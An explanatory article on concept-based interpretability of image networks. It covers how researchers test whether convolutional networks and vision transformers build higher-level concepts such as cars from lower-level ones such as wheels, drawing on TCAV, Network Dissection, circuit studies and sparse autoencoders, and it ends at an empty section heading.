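# Concept hierarchies for explaining neural networks: how higher-level concepts are built from lower-level ones

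## What makes one concept higher than another?

Concept-based explanation is a branch of interpretability research that describes what a neural network has learned in terms people already use, such as "striped", "fur" or "wheel", instead of in pixels or raw internal numbers. A concept here is any property of inputs that people can name or recognise, such as a colour, texture, part, object or category. Most methods return a list of concepts, each with a score for how much it matters to the network's answer.

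People know that a wheel is part of a car and that a car is a kind of vehicle. A concept hierarchy uses relations like these to place some concepts above others, and researchers have asked for years whether image networks form such hierarchies without being trained to. "Above" can mean different things. A car is above a wheel because the wheel is part of it, whereas a vehicle is above a car because it is the more general category. Many papers also call a concept high-level merely because it appears late in the network's processing.

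### From pixels to class scores

The classic image classifier is the convolutional network. A colour photograph enters it as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. The first layer has a set of filters, which are small blocks of weights, often three pixels high and three wide. The layer places a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number underneath it, adds the products, and writes the sum into a new grid. Then it moves the filter along and repeats. Most networks change any negative sum to zero. A filter with negative weights on its left side and positive weights on its right produces large numbers wherever the image goes from dark to bright from left to right, so its grid maps vertical edges. Training, rather than an engineer, sets these weights, adjusting them a little at a time until the network's answers fit the labels on the training images.

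Each filter's output grid is one channel, or feature map. Each second-layer filter takes all of the first layer's channels as input, so it can combine "vertical edge here" with "horizontal edge just below" and produce a large number at corners. A third layer works on the output of the second, and so on. Layer depth is the number of these steps between the image and a given layer. A unit is one neuron, or one channel, whose response a researcher can record.

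Deeper units can also be influenced by more of the image. The patch that can influence a unit is called its receptive field. With filters three pixels wide, the receptive field is 3 pixels across in layer one, 5 in layer two and 7 in layer three. Networks usually shrink their grids between some layers, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each two-by-two block. After one such shrinking, each further layer widens the field by 4 pixels instead of 2. If a car spans 150 pixels of a photograph, an early unit can't detect the whole car because most of it lies outside the unit's receptive field.

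The last layers condense the earlier layers' output into one number per class, called the class score or logit, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score. Many networks in this literature were trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes, including "police van", "tow truck" and "sports car".

### Pointing at a concept inside a network

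The channels aren't labeled, so anyone who claims that a network "has" the concept wheel must point to something inside the network and show that it corresponds to wheels.

The simplest candidate for representing a concept is a single unit, such as a channel that responds strongly to wheels and weakly to everything else. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) warn in their survey, *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, that this can be too simple, because networks spread information over many units. One channel can also carry several concepts at once, which is called superposition. Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, cite this as a problem with earlier work that interpreted single filters as object parts.

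A concept vector can represent a concept that is spread across many units. In a layer with $m$ units, one image produces $m$ numbers, which form a point in an $m$-dimensional space. A concept vector for wheels is a direction in that space, and the further activations lie along it, the more they resemble those of wheel images. To find this direction, researchers usually train a probe, which is a simple classifier that uses the layer's activations to distinguish images with the concept from images without it.

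Unlike both of these approaches, clustering doesn't require somebody to think of "wheel" beforehand. Researchers cut many images into pieces, pass the pieces through the network, and group those whose activations lie close together. The centre of each group then stands for a concept. A person still has to look at the group and find a word for it, and sometimes no word fits, which raises the question of whether a nameless cluster is a concept at all. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, concede that a concept is hard to define precisely and instead ask for three properties: an example of the concept should mean something on its own, the examples should resemble one another, and the concept's presence should matter to the prediction.

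The newest candidate is a feature of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second model, which researchers train on the activations of the network under study. It rewrites each activation vector $a$ as a short weighted sum,

$$a \approx b + \sum_i z_i d_i ,$$

where $b$ is a constant, the $d_i$ are directions from a large learned dictionary, and almost all the weights $z_i$ are zero for any one image. Each dictionary entry is a feature, and $z_i$ measures how active it is. The hope is that one feature goes with one concept. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, describe SAEs as a widely used framework for discovering concepts without labels in large models.

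### Counting how often a concept helps

A successful probe shows that the information is present in a layer, but not that the network's answer depends on it. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, addressed this with a method called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which much of the later work builds on. TCAV can test, for example, whether "striped" matters to the class "zebra".

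1. Collect a set of striped images and a set of random images. Thirty pictures per concept from a search engine sometimes sufficed.
2. Feed both sets to the finished network and record the activations at one layer $l$. Write $f_l(x)$ for the activations of image $x$.
3. Train a linear probe to separate the two sets. Its boundary is a flat surface in activation space. The vector $v_C$ perpendicular to that surface, pointing to the striped side, is the concept vector.
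4. Take photographs of zebras. For each one, work out whether the zebra score $h_k$ would rise if the activations moved a tiny distance along $v_C$. This is the directional derivative $S_C(x) = \nabla h_k(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C$.
5. Count. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which $S_C(x)$ is positive.

If 45 of 50 zebra photographs have a positive derivative, the score is 0.9. A score of 0.5 means that "striped" raises the network's zebra output as often as it lowers it. Any set of images, even a random one, yields some vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training with fresh random images, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. This test ruled out a spuriously high score of "dotted" for zebras. The results that passed showed that "red" was important for predicting fire engines and "striped" for predicting zebras in two networks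 from the mid-2010s, GoogLeNet and Inception V3.

The TCAV score doesn't measure how strongly a concept affects a class, because step 5 counts only the sign of the derivative. A concept that raises the class score very slightly in every image gets a perfect 1.0, the same as a concept that determines the classification. De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the problem in *Visual-TCAV*. They trained small networks on pictures of cucumbers, taxis and zebras, with a letter tag pasted onto anything from none to all of the pictures, and then tested the networks on pictures with the wrong tags. The drop in accuracy showed how much each network relied on the tag. The TCAV scores stayed high for both tag and object and mostly failed to track changes in that reliance. Kim and colleagues had run a similar test with written captions and reported a close match between score and reliance,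 so the failure isn't universal. Still, a high TCAV score is good evidence that a concept raises the class score and poor evidence of how much.

### A flat explanation of a police van

Ghorbani and colleagues automated the choice of concepts. Their algorithm, ACE, starts from 50 photographs of one class and cuts each of them up three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. It clusters the segments by their activations, discards stray clusters, and gives each remaining cluster a TCAV score. For the class "police van" in Inception V3, the result comes down to something like this:

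| Concept found in the police-van photographs | Importance for "police van" |
|---|---|
| Tyre | High |
| Police logo and lettering | High |
| Asphalt | Not important |

This is a flat explanation of a whole class. It lists concepts and their importance scores, but no relations between the concepts. De Santis and colleagues compute importance for a single photograph, but the result for each photograph is still a set of concepts with one score each.

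Flat explanations are informative. Across 100 ImageNet classes, Ghorbani and colleagues found that removing the five most important concepts from images made the network misclassify more than 80% of those it had previously classified correctly. But flat explanations don't show how concepts are related. For "carousel", ACE returned lights, poles and seats as separate entries, with no part links to show that they belong to one machine. In another example, it returned wavy ocean, calm ocean and shiny ocean, all with similarly high scores, but no kind links to identify them as varieties of the same thing.

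De Santis and colleagues caution that concepts such as "car" and "wheel" can be hierarchically related, so their importance scores don't add up to a total. If "wheel" gets 0.3 and "car" gets 0.5, some of the wheel's score may already be counted in the car's, and a flat list of concepts doesn't show how much.

### Part, kind and depth

Whether "car" is a high-level concept depends on the ordering. It is at the top of a part-whole hierarchy that runs from edge to wheel to car, but in the middle of a kind hierarchy that runs from sports car to car to vehicle.

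| Ordering | Example, from low to high | What a link means |
|---|---|---|
| Part-whole | edge, wheel, car | The lower concept is a piece of the higher one |
| Kind | sports car, car, vehicle | Every instance of the lower concept is an instance of the higher one |
| Layer depth | layer 1, layer 5, layer 13 | The later layer computes on the output of the earlier one |

A wheel is part of a car, but at the bottom of the part-whole chain, an edge is part of the picture of a wheel rather than the wheel itself. Researchers mostly accept this inconsistency because the network only receives pictures.

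The usual reference for kinds is WordNet, a lexical database that groups synonyms into sets and links each set to more general ones. Its kind links organise the ImageNet classes, so a husky is a dog and a dog is an animal. Other arrangements are equally possible, because any hierarchy of kinds reflects someone's purpose or the patterns in some dataset. Lee and colleagues point out that dog and cat can also go together under "pet", which is more useful than the zoological grouping for predicting which animals appear next to people. They also compare WordNet's tree with one that other researchers extracted by clustering the concept vectors in the last layer of a ResNet, another convolutional design. That tree groups concepts by how similar their typical backgrounds look.

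A concept has no layer depth of its own. We can only say at which layers a probe can read it. Kim and colleagues found that probes for colours did well throughout the network, while probes for objects did better in the later layers. Being readable near the output doesn't make "red" an abstract concept. Depth matches the hierarchy of kinds even less well, in which "vehicle" is higher than "sports car". ImageNet's labels are mostly specific concepts near the bottom of that hierarchy, so the final layer of a network trained on them gives a score for "sports car" but none for "vehicle".

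### AND over parts, OR over kinds

A car is roughly a body AND wheels AND windows, in a suitable arrangement. A vehicle is a car OR a truck OR a bus. A single artificial neuron can compute either function, depending on its threshold. Suppose a neuron adds up three inputs, each 0 or 1, and fires if the sum exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 2.5, it fires only when all three inputs are on, which is AND. With a threshold of 0.5, it fires when at least one input is on, which is OR. The weights are the same in both cases, so to someone who looks only at the connections, the three positive links into "car" from its parts look the same as the three positive links into "vehicle" from its subtypes.

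Removing an input can distinguish a detector that works by AND from one that works by OR. Painting out the wheels in a photograph of a car should weaken the response of a car detector that works by AND. Switching off the "sports car" input while the photograph shows a truck should not affect a vehicle detector that works by OR. In practice, recognising a whole object is less strict than AND. If each of three parts counts as 1, a threshold of 1.5 requires any two of them, and a network needs a similar rule to recognise a car partly hidden by a hedge.

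The two relations also support different inferences. A child kind implies its parent, so a picture that shows a sports car shows a car by definition. The reverse doesn't hold, since most cars aren't sports cars. Parts give no guarantee in either direction. A visible wheel may belong to a bicycle, and a photograph of a car from above may show no wheels.

Lee and colleagues argue that because heads are parts of people, a network that detects a head should also detect a person, and that it could be held to this as a consistency rule. The rule is sensible for human heads in street scenes, because a living person's head is attached to a body and detecting pedestrians matters. It doesn't hold for parts in general, since a wheel can appear without a car. By contrast, "sports cars are cars" describes a category and its subtype, so no photograph could show an exception to it.

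In images, location also helps distinguish kinds from parts. Sports car, car and vehicle all occupy the same pixels, while a wheel occupies a small region within the car's. Whatever is true of all vehicles is also true of cars, but what is true of a car, such as seating four people, need not be true of its wheels.

Several recent methods infer hierarchy from statistics alone. *CFM* (2026), which presents a vision model with its own concept graph, makes concept A the parent of concept B if A is active reliably enough wherever B is active. One of its example graphs has "motor car" as a parent with more specific children. The rule captures the fact that anything of the child kind, such as a sports car, is also of the parent kind. But if nearly every wheel in the image collection is on a car, and the car concept is active over the wheels, then "wheel" also meets the rule and is placed under "car"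 alongside "sports car". Co-activation can't distinguish a part from a subtype in such a collection.

### How different papers use "higher-level"

*HINT* (Wang, Lee and Qi, 2022) calls less abstract concepts low-level and more abstract ones high-level, so husky is lower than dog, and dog is lower than animal. It orders concepts by kind, using links from WordNet. The top category in its example is the WordNet entry "whole", which covers animals, persons and plants. An animal is a kind of whole in this hierarchy, not a part of one, though the name may suggest otherwise.

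Kowal and colleagues treat a concept as higher when the network builds it from concepts in earlier layers. In their graph for the class "tow truck", the concept "wheel on the road" is in a middle layer and is built from wheels and asphalt in the layer before. This is closest to the part-whole ordering, though "wheel on the road" is a fragment of a scene rather than an object, and asphalt is not part of a truck. Because the graph's links run only from earlier layers to later ones, a concept is always in a later layer than the concepts it is built from.

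Ghorbani and colleagues refer to a complete hierarchy of concepts, from textures to parts to objects. The levels in their method correspond to the size of the image segments, but the output is still a flat list.

Grandien and colleagues order concepts by generality and require a parent concept to be active whenever its child is. Their examples include "tennis" under "sport", where one is a kind of the other, and "tennis racket" under "tennis", where it isn't. They defend the second as a more general relationship, in which the racket is a specific aspect of tennis. They also write that part-whole hierarchies, like kind hierarchies, order concepts from general to specific. This seems wrong, because a wheel is smaller than a car but isn't a more specific kind of car. In both the racket example and "sports cars are cars", the first thing rarely appears in photographs without the second. For sports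 cars this follows from the meaning of the words, but for rackets it depends on where people photograph them, and a racket on a shop shelf is an exception.

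## Do later layers detect more abstract things?

In the usual account of a convolutional network, early layers detect edges and colours, middle layers detect textures and parts, and late layers detect whole objects. Much of the evidence comes from studies between 2013 and 2020, in which researchers worked out what made individual units respond.

### Running the network backwards

Anyone can print a first-layer filter's weights as a small picture, but a deeper filter's weights apply to channels instead of pixels and don't form one. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, got round this by projecting a unit's response back down to the pixels, a technique called deconvolution. Their network closely resembled AlexNet, the winner of the 2012 ImageNet competition. It had five convolutional layers, and they trained it on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs.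 The projection works like this:

1. Feed in a photograph and record every activation. Wherever the network shrinks a grid, also record where in each block the largest value was.
2. Pick one activation and set all the others in its layer to zero.
3. Undo the shrinking by putting each value back at its recorded position.
4. Set negative values to zero, as the network itself does.
5. Apply the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally, which spreads each value over the inputs that contributed to it.
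6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each layer below, down to the pixels.

The result looks like a fragment of the photograph in which the details that activated the unit stand out. It explains only one response to one photograph, because step 3 reuses positions from that photograph. Zeiler and Fergus therefore show a channel's nine strongest responses side by side.

"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" reports that AlexNet's first layer had filters for very fine and very coarse patterns, with little in between. In the paper's own network, layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Layer 3 responded to textures, such as mesh, and to printed text. Layer 4 was more specific to particular classes, with channels for dogs' faces and birds' legs. Layer 5 responded to entire objects, such as keyboards and dogs in various poses. But even this last convolutional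 layer didn't respond only to objects. One of its channels responded to image patches that seemed to have little in common, and projecting its activations back to pixels showed that it was detecting the grass behind the objects.

"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" checked its projections, which map a channel's activity back to pixels, by sliding a grey square across photographs. Covering a Pomeranian's face weakened the layer-5 channel whose projection showed the face, which suggests that the projections are accurate. In a photograph of a car, the strongest layer-5 channel responded to lettering on the car, but the classifier's answer depended most on the wheel. A strong response is therefore poor evidence that the network relies on what the channel detects.

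They also hid the same facial feature in five photographs of dogs and measured how consistent the resulting change in activations was across the dogs. In layer 5, hiding an eye or the nose had more consistent effects than hiding a random patch (disagreement scores of 0.067 to 0.079, against 0.107 for random patches). By layer 7, one of the network's final layers, the difference had almost vanished. With only five dogs, this is weak evidence that parts are easier to trace in the middle of a network than at its end.

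Nobody quantified these observations, which weakens them as evidence. Zeiler and Fergus looked at a random selection of channels and described what they saw. The survey *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) calls such subjective interpretation, usually by the people who developed the method, a major limitation of visualisation.

### Bed detectors in a network that only learned scenes

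Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, used outside raters instead. They compared two networks with AlexNet's design, one trained to recognize ImageNet's object classes and the other to recognize 205 kinds of scene, using 2.4 million photographs from a collection called Places. The Places labels name scenes, such as "bedroom" and "art gallery", so the second network's training included no labels for objects such as beds or paintings.

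They first tested which objects the scene network needed. They took photographs in which the objects had been outlined by hand and repeatedly deleted the object whose removal lowered the correct scene's score least, until the network got the scene wrong. The bed remained in 87% of bedrooms and the window in only 21%. Bookcases remained in 96% of bookstores, and paintings in 81% of art galleries. The network evidently uses beds to recognise bedrooms, though this doesn't show that any single unit detects them.

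The researchers took the 60 images that activated each unit most strongly, cut out the regions responsible, and showed them to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers named the common theme in their own words, marked the images that didn't fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six levels: simple elements and colours, materials and textures, surfaces, object parts, objects, or scenes. In each layer, about 60% of the units had a theme that fitted more than three quarters of their images. Among those units, simple elements and colours were more common in the early layers, and objects and scenes were more common in the later ones.

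Of the 256 units in the scene network's last convolutional layer, 115 detected no object. The rest included 15 units for buildings and 6 for lamps, each specialising in one type of lamp. The scene network had more object detectors than the network trained on object labels. Zhou and colleagues found that the number of units per object correlated more strongly with how often the object was the best clue for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how common it was (0.54). What a late layer detects seems to depend heavily on what helps with the training task.

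### Scoring a unit against labelled pixels

Paying people to label units doesn't scale to networks with thousands of them. Bau, Zhou and colleagues automated the labelling in *Network Dissection* (2017), using a dataset called Broden. It merges five existing image collections and covers 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to parts, objects and scenes. Most of its labels apply to individual pixels, and a pixel can have several. For example, a dark pixel on a cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

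To score unit $k$, they run all the Broden images through the network and find the threshold that the unit's response exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. They then enlarge the unit's response map to the size of the photograph and keep the pixels above the threshold. These pixels form the mask $M_k$. If $L_c$ is the set of pixels labelled with concept $c$, the score is the intersection over union, summed over the images $x$:

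$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the score exceeds 0.04, and it takes the name of its best-scoring concept.

Suppose a unit's mask covers 10,000 pixels in total, wheels cover 30,000, and 4,000 pixels are in both. The union is 10,000 + 30,000 − 4,000 = 36,000 pixels, so the score for "wheel" is 4,000 / 36,000, or about 0.11. If cars cover 200,000 pixels and 9,000 of the mask's pixels fall on them, the score for "car" is 9,000 / 201,000, or about 0.045. The unit passes for both concepts but counts in the tally only as a wheel detector.

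The mask's fixed size also limits the score. If the mask covers 0.5% of the pixels, a concept that covers 20% of them can't score above 0.005 / 0.20 = 0.025, even if the whole mask falls on it. A very rare concept can't pass either, because the mask is much larger than the concept. The exact limits vary because Bau and colleagues count only images that have labels of the relevant type. Still, a concept's size, and not only the network, may affect whether a detector is found.

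A unit with a low score can also be a useful detector. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) describe an airplane unit in a scene network that scored only 0.09. They told ImageNet's two aircraft classes from all its other classes with 85.6% accuracy by checking whether the unit's peak response passed a fixed value. Guessing would give 50%.

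### Counting detectors layer by layer

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) gives the clearest counts by layer. Its table covers the five convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained on scenes, and sorts units by descriptions that people wrote and other people confirmed, so the counts don't depend on the 0.04 cut-off.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
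|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Units with a confirmed description | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |

Among units with a confirmed description, the share of colour units falls from 63% in layer 1 to 6% in layer 5, while the share of object units rises from 4% to 59%. This strongly supports the general trend that later layers detect more abstract things.

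But in the table, part detectors don't appear before object detectors, as one would expect if the network built objects out of nameable parts. Layer 2 has 22 object units and no part units, and from layer 3 onwards object units outnumber part units by about seven or eight to one. There are two reasons to treat this result cautiously. First, some of the early object labels are doubtful, since raters accepted only 68% of them in layer 2, against 90% in layer 5. Second, this network was trained to recognize scenes, whose parts are objects. In the 2014 study, the network trained on object classes had more part units than the scene network, and they were most common around layer 4.

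In a deeper network, the order is a little closer to the textbook one. Bau and colleagues examined VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers, after training on 365 kinds of scene. They widened the mask to the top 1% of responses and used a segmentation model to label the pixels. The number of different parts with a matching unit peaked at 25 in layer 11 and fell to 22 in layer 13, the last. Over the same two layers, the number of kinds of object with a matching unit rose from 28 to 51. Eight colours had a matching unit in both layers, so late layers add objects without losing simple properties.

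The same study tested whether the network uses these object units to classify scenes. Switching off four of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer, the ones that detected snow, mountains, houses and trees, cut the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%. With 20 units off, accuracy fell to 53.5%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. This is causal evidence that the network uses object detectors to recognise scenes, but it covers only the last step, from objects to a scene label.

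In a network that generates images, later layers are not always more abstract. Bau and colleagues also dissected a 15-layer generator that turns random numbers into pictures of kitchens. Its units matched the most objects and parts in layer 5, because the later layers have to produce pixels.

### Wheels but no headlights

Papers often assumed that late filters correspond to object parts. *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari, 2016) tested this on 105 labelled parts of 16 object classes, using an AlexNet fine-tuned to locate objects.

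They deliberately made the test easy. They cropped each photograph to the object so that the background couldn't cause false alarms, and they reused images from the network's training. For each filter and part, they trained a helper model to move and resize the filter's detection box to fit the part. They also searched for the best combination of filters for each part, which averaged about 19 filters in layer 5. They scored the results by average precision, which is high (up to 100) only if the filters find most instances of a part and rarely fire on anything else.

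Only 34 of the 105 parts scored above 30, the study's threshold for counting a part as present in the network. The mean score rose with depth, from 9.6 in layer 1 to 24.2 in layer 5. Wheels, heads and torsos scored well, while headlights, eyes and tails scored badly. Small parts were not always detected best in layer 5. The best filter for cats' eyes, for example, scored 10.8 in layer 3 but 4.3 in layer 5.

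Even 34 may be too high. The best layer-1 filter scored 43 on cows' torsos and 73 on bottles' bodies, although a layer-1 filter is only 11 pixels wide and can't recognise either. In a photograph cropped to a cow, the torso is in a fairly predictable place, so the helper can enlarge a tiny box to cover it. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues report that, without the helper, layer-1 filters score zero on cows' torsos. Some of the large parts that passed in layer 5 probably had similar help.

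Under a more lenient criterion, which ignores false alarms and only requires a combination to find half of a part's instances, 71 of the 105 parts pass. So many filters respond to a part but also to many other things.

They also started from the filters and looked for parts. Two annotators examined the ten strongest responses of each layer-5 filter within each object class. In a given class, only 7% of the filters responded consistently to a part, 3% to background and 10% to something else, such as a colour or a fragment of a part. Most of the others responded to nothing the annotators could identify. But among the roughly nine filters per class that contributed most to recognition, 40% responded to a part, which may explain why earlier researchers thought part detectors were everywhere. The results also count against a literal reading of the hierarchy, in which the network has one detector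 for each part a person would name. The network has detectors for some parts, mostly large or distinctive ones, and recognises objects partly by patches that have no name.

### Labels and units that respond to several things

A count of detectors can only include concepts that the dataset labels. The annotators in the parts study named 29 parts that their dataset didn't label, such as bicycle spokes and car grilles. The choice of label can also change the level of abstraction assigned to a unit. Human raters described one layer-4 unit in the scene-trained AlexNet as a window detector, while Network Dissection matched it to the texture "chequered". For another unit in the same layer, the raters wrote "horizontal lines" and Network Dissection chose "crosswalk".

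Some units also respond to several concepts. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found a filter that responded to wheels in photographs of cars, legs in photographs of cows and paws in photographs of cats. It might detect something these have in common, such as whatever touches the ground, or it might detect several unrelated things. Bau and colleagues found a unit in GoogLeNet that responded to both horses and dogs, and another that responded to white ellipsoids and jets. The first could detect a more general kind of animal. Network Dissection can't show whether it does, because it keeps only the best label for each unit and would count both "dog" and "animal" detectors as object detectors. Its counts therefore provide evidence about the part-whole hierarchy but almost none about the hierarchy of kinds, which other researchers have studied with probes.

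A layer can also contain information about a concept without any single unit detecting it. In 2017, Bau and colleagues rotated the activations of AlexNet's layer 5, so that each new unit was a random mixture of the old ones. The rotation doesn't change the network's output if the next layer undoes it, but the rotated layer had detectors for 80% fewer distinct concepts. The original units therefore match concepts far more often than random mixtures do. But a low count of detected concepts isn't evidence of missing information, since a layer with no wheel unit may still have a concept vector for wheels.

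### Is it only the size of the window?

Deeper units have larger receptive fields, so they can respond to larger patterns whether or not the network has learned anything abstract. Zhou and colleagues measured these fields in 2014 by covering small patches of an image and recording which ones changed a unit's response. In the scene network, the region that affected the response grew from about 18 pixels across in the first layer to 72 in the last convolutional layer, where the theoretical limit was 195. We can infer little about abstraction from the lack of bed detectors in layer 1, because its units respond to such a small region.

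But window size can't be the whole explanation, because networks of the same design develop different detectors. Bau and colleagues compared AlexNet-type networks trained on different tasks. Those trained without human labels, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, had many texture detectors in layer 5 but relatively few object detectors, although their windows were about as large as those of the scene network. A large window makes an object detector possible, but whether one develops seems to depend on the training task.

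### Order without construction

Zeiler and Fergus and the dissection work don't show that image networks build their later concepts from their earlier ones, though people often draw that conclusion. *Learning Hierarchically-Structured Concepts* (Lynch and Mallmann-Trenn, 2019) cites both as showing that lower layers represent basic concepts and higher layers successively higher-level ones. It then studies a mathematical model in which a neuron for "human" fires when enough of the neurons for the parts of a human fire. The model, which the paper presents as a deliberately simplified first step, shows how a layered network could build concepts this way.

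Suppose layer 4 has a wheel unit and layer 5 has a car unit. The car unit might depend on the wheel unit, or it might instead combine layer-4 responses to shiny paint, straight edges and asphalt. The tallies would be the same in both cases, because they describe each unit on its own. Telling the two cases apart requires evidence about the connections between layers.

### Vision transformers

These results come from older convolutional networks, and the reasons for the ordering don't necessarily apply to newer designs. Many current vision models are transformers, which cut an image into patches and, in every layer, let each patch take in information from all the others. Even a first-layer unit can therefore be influenced by the entire image, so transformers don't have the limit that keeps a convolutional network's early layers from detecting whole objects. The measurements are also harder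 to repeat on transformers. Lee and colleagues point out that nearly all methods for finding concepts in regions of an image assume that a unit's response belongs to a particular place in the image, and transformers weaken that link.

Researchers studying transformers have started to use sparse autoencoder (SAE) features instead of units. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16,384 features on activations from DINOv3, a large vision transformer that learned from images without human labels. They checked the features against ADE20K, a collection of photographs with outlined objects. For 26% of ADE20K classes, at least one feature reached an average precision of 0.3 (30 on the scale used above), compared with 8% for directions found by principal component analysis, an older statistical method.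 The best feature for "person" covered the whole person. The same approach found parts of fish, such as heads and dorsal fins.

So a modern network can develop object and part features without labels, whereas the label-free networks of 2017 mostly didn't develop object features, at least in single units. But the ADE20K comparison uses only DINOv3's final layer, so it can't show whether colours and textures come first in a transformer. Testing that would require a count at every layer, like the one for AlexNet. If a transformer showed the same order, it would be stronger evidence of learned abstraction than AlexNet was, because small receptive fields couldn't explain that order.

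## Are later concepts computed from earlier ones?

Anyone can read the weights between a wheel detector and a car detector in a convolutional network. Interpreting them is harder, because a weight of 0.3 from one channel to another means little until someone has worked out what both channels respond to. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) did this work for InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), and report in *Zoom In* that they spent thousands of hours studying individual units. They call a group of detectors, together with the weights connecting them, a circuit.

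### Wheels at the bottom, windows at the top

One unit in layer 4c of InceptionV1, somewhat past the middle of the network, responds to cars, and its inputs include wheel and window detectors from earlier layers. Each connection is a convolution, so a small grid of weights connects the wheel detector to the car detector, with one weight for each relative position. Olah and colleagues found that the car unit responds to wheels at the bottom of its image patch and to car windows at the top.

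Suppose the weights from the wheel detector are 2 along the bottom row of the grid, 0 in the middle and −1 along the top. If the wheel detector fires with strength 1 at two places in the bottom row, it adds 4 to the car unit's input. In an upside-down photograph, the same two wheels would be in the top row and would subtract 2. This is close to the AND over parts described earlier, including the requirement that the parts be suitably arranged.

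These weights are better evidence that later concepts are built from earlier ones than a count of detectors is. A positive weight from the wheel detector means that a wheel in that position raises the car unit's input. The weights don't show how much of the car unit's response comes from wheels and windows, and how much from the many smaller connections that nobody has interpreted. For many units, the published weights are also slightly simplified. InceptionV1 often compresses its channels before applying a larger filter, and the researchers multiplied the weights of the two steps together, ignoring that the network sets negative values to zero between them.

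Olah and colleagues argue that claims about circuits are falsifiable, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what changes when its weights are edited. But they report no such test of the car circuit, such as silencing the wheel detector to see whether the car unit weakens, or flipping its grid of weights to see whether the car unit then prefers wheels at the top. So the car example shows that a wheel detector feeds a car detector, but not how much the car detector depends on it.

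The hierarchy is also less neat above the car unit. In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over several units that mainly respond to dogs, so there is no dedicated car detector. Olah and colleagues suggest that this superposition saves units, and that later layers can still separate the two signals as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. But it makes the connections harder to interpret. If one unit with five unrelated meanings feeds another with five, the connection between them could stand for any of 25 relations between concepts.

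### Curves built from smaller curves

The same group studied curves much more thoroughly than cars. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020, *Curve Detectors*) spent months on ten units in layer 3b, each of which responds to curves facing a particular way. They first had to show that the units detect curves rather than something that often appears with them, such as clocks.

The researchers drew artificial curves with different orientations and radii. The best drawings raised a unit's response up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. When they rotated photographs that activated one unit, that unit gradually stopped firing and the unit for the next orientation started. Cammarata also sorted over 800 photographs by hand, without seeing how strongly one unit had responded to them. Clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of that unit's expected output. Some of the rest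 came from faint curves he had missed. The researchers found these by tracing the response back to the layer below.

Curve units appear in four consecutive layers. In the first two, they also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way. In layer 3b, the third, this weak response is gone. In layer 4a, the fourth, some curve units specialise in particular things, such as the round tops of cups and pans seen at an angle.

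The weights explain much of this. Olah and colleagues report that the curve units in layer 3b get most of their input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors. A simple curve detector connects to a full one with the same orientation through a five-by-five grid of weights, and the positive weights form a curve. At each point along that curve, the later unit adds up evidence for a short piece of curve running in the right direction. Simple curve detectors facing the opposite way have negative weights, which is probably why the secondary response disappears. The pattern is the same for each orientation but rotated, so anyone who understands one of the ten units mostly understands the others.

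The strongest test was to build the circuit from scratch. Olah's slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, describe a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of units over five layers, leading up to curve detectors. The program set the weights according to the researchers' account of how the circuit works, without any training. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared the hand-built units with the trained ones on artificial curves and found that they responded in roughly the same way across a range of radii and orientations.

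This shows that the described steps are enough to produce a curve detector, which no one has shown for the car unit. The trained network may also detect curves in other ways. Because the comparison used artificial curves, it also gives little evidence of how well the hand-built units would work on cluttered real photographs. Even in the trained units, barely visible changes to a drawn curve can change responses by several standard deviations.

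The account of the curve family was also incomplete. The ten units left gaps at some orientations, and units that respond to two orientations at once filled them only partly. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) trained SAEs on the network's early layers and found further curve detectors in those gaps. The SAEs also split some units with several meanings into features with fewer meanings. A circuit described only in terms of units can therefore miss some of its parts.

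*Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) says this body of work gives "strong visual intuition" for how simple features combine into complex ones. That seems about right for the car example, but the curve studies provide much more than intuition.

### Dog heads that face left or right

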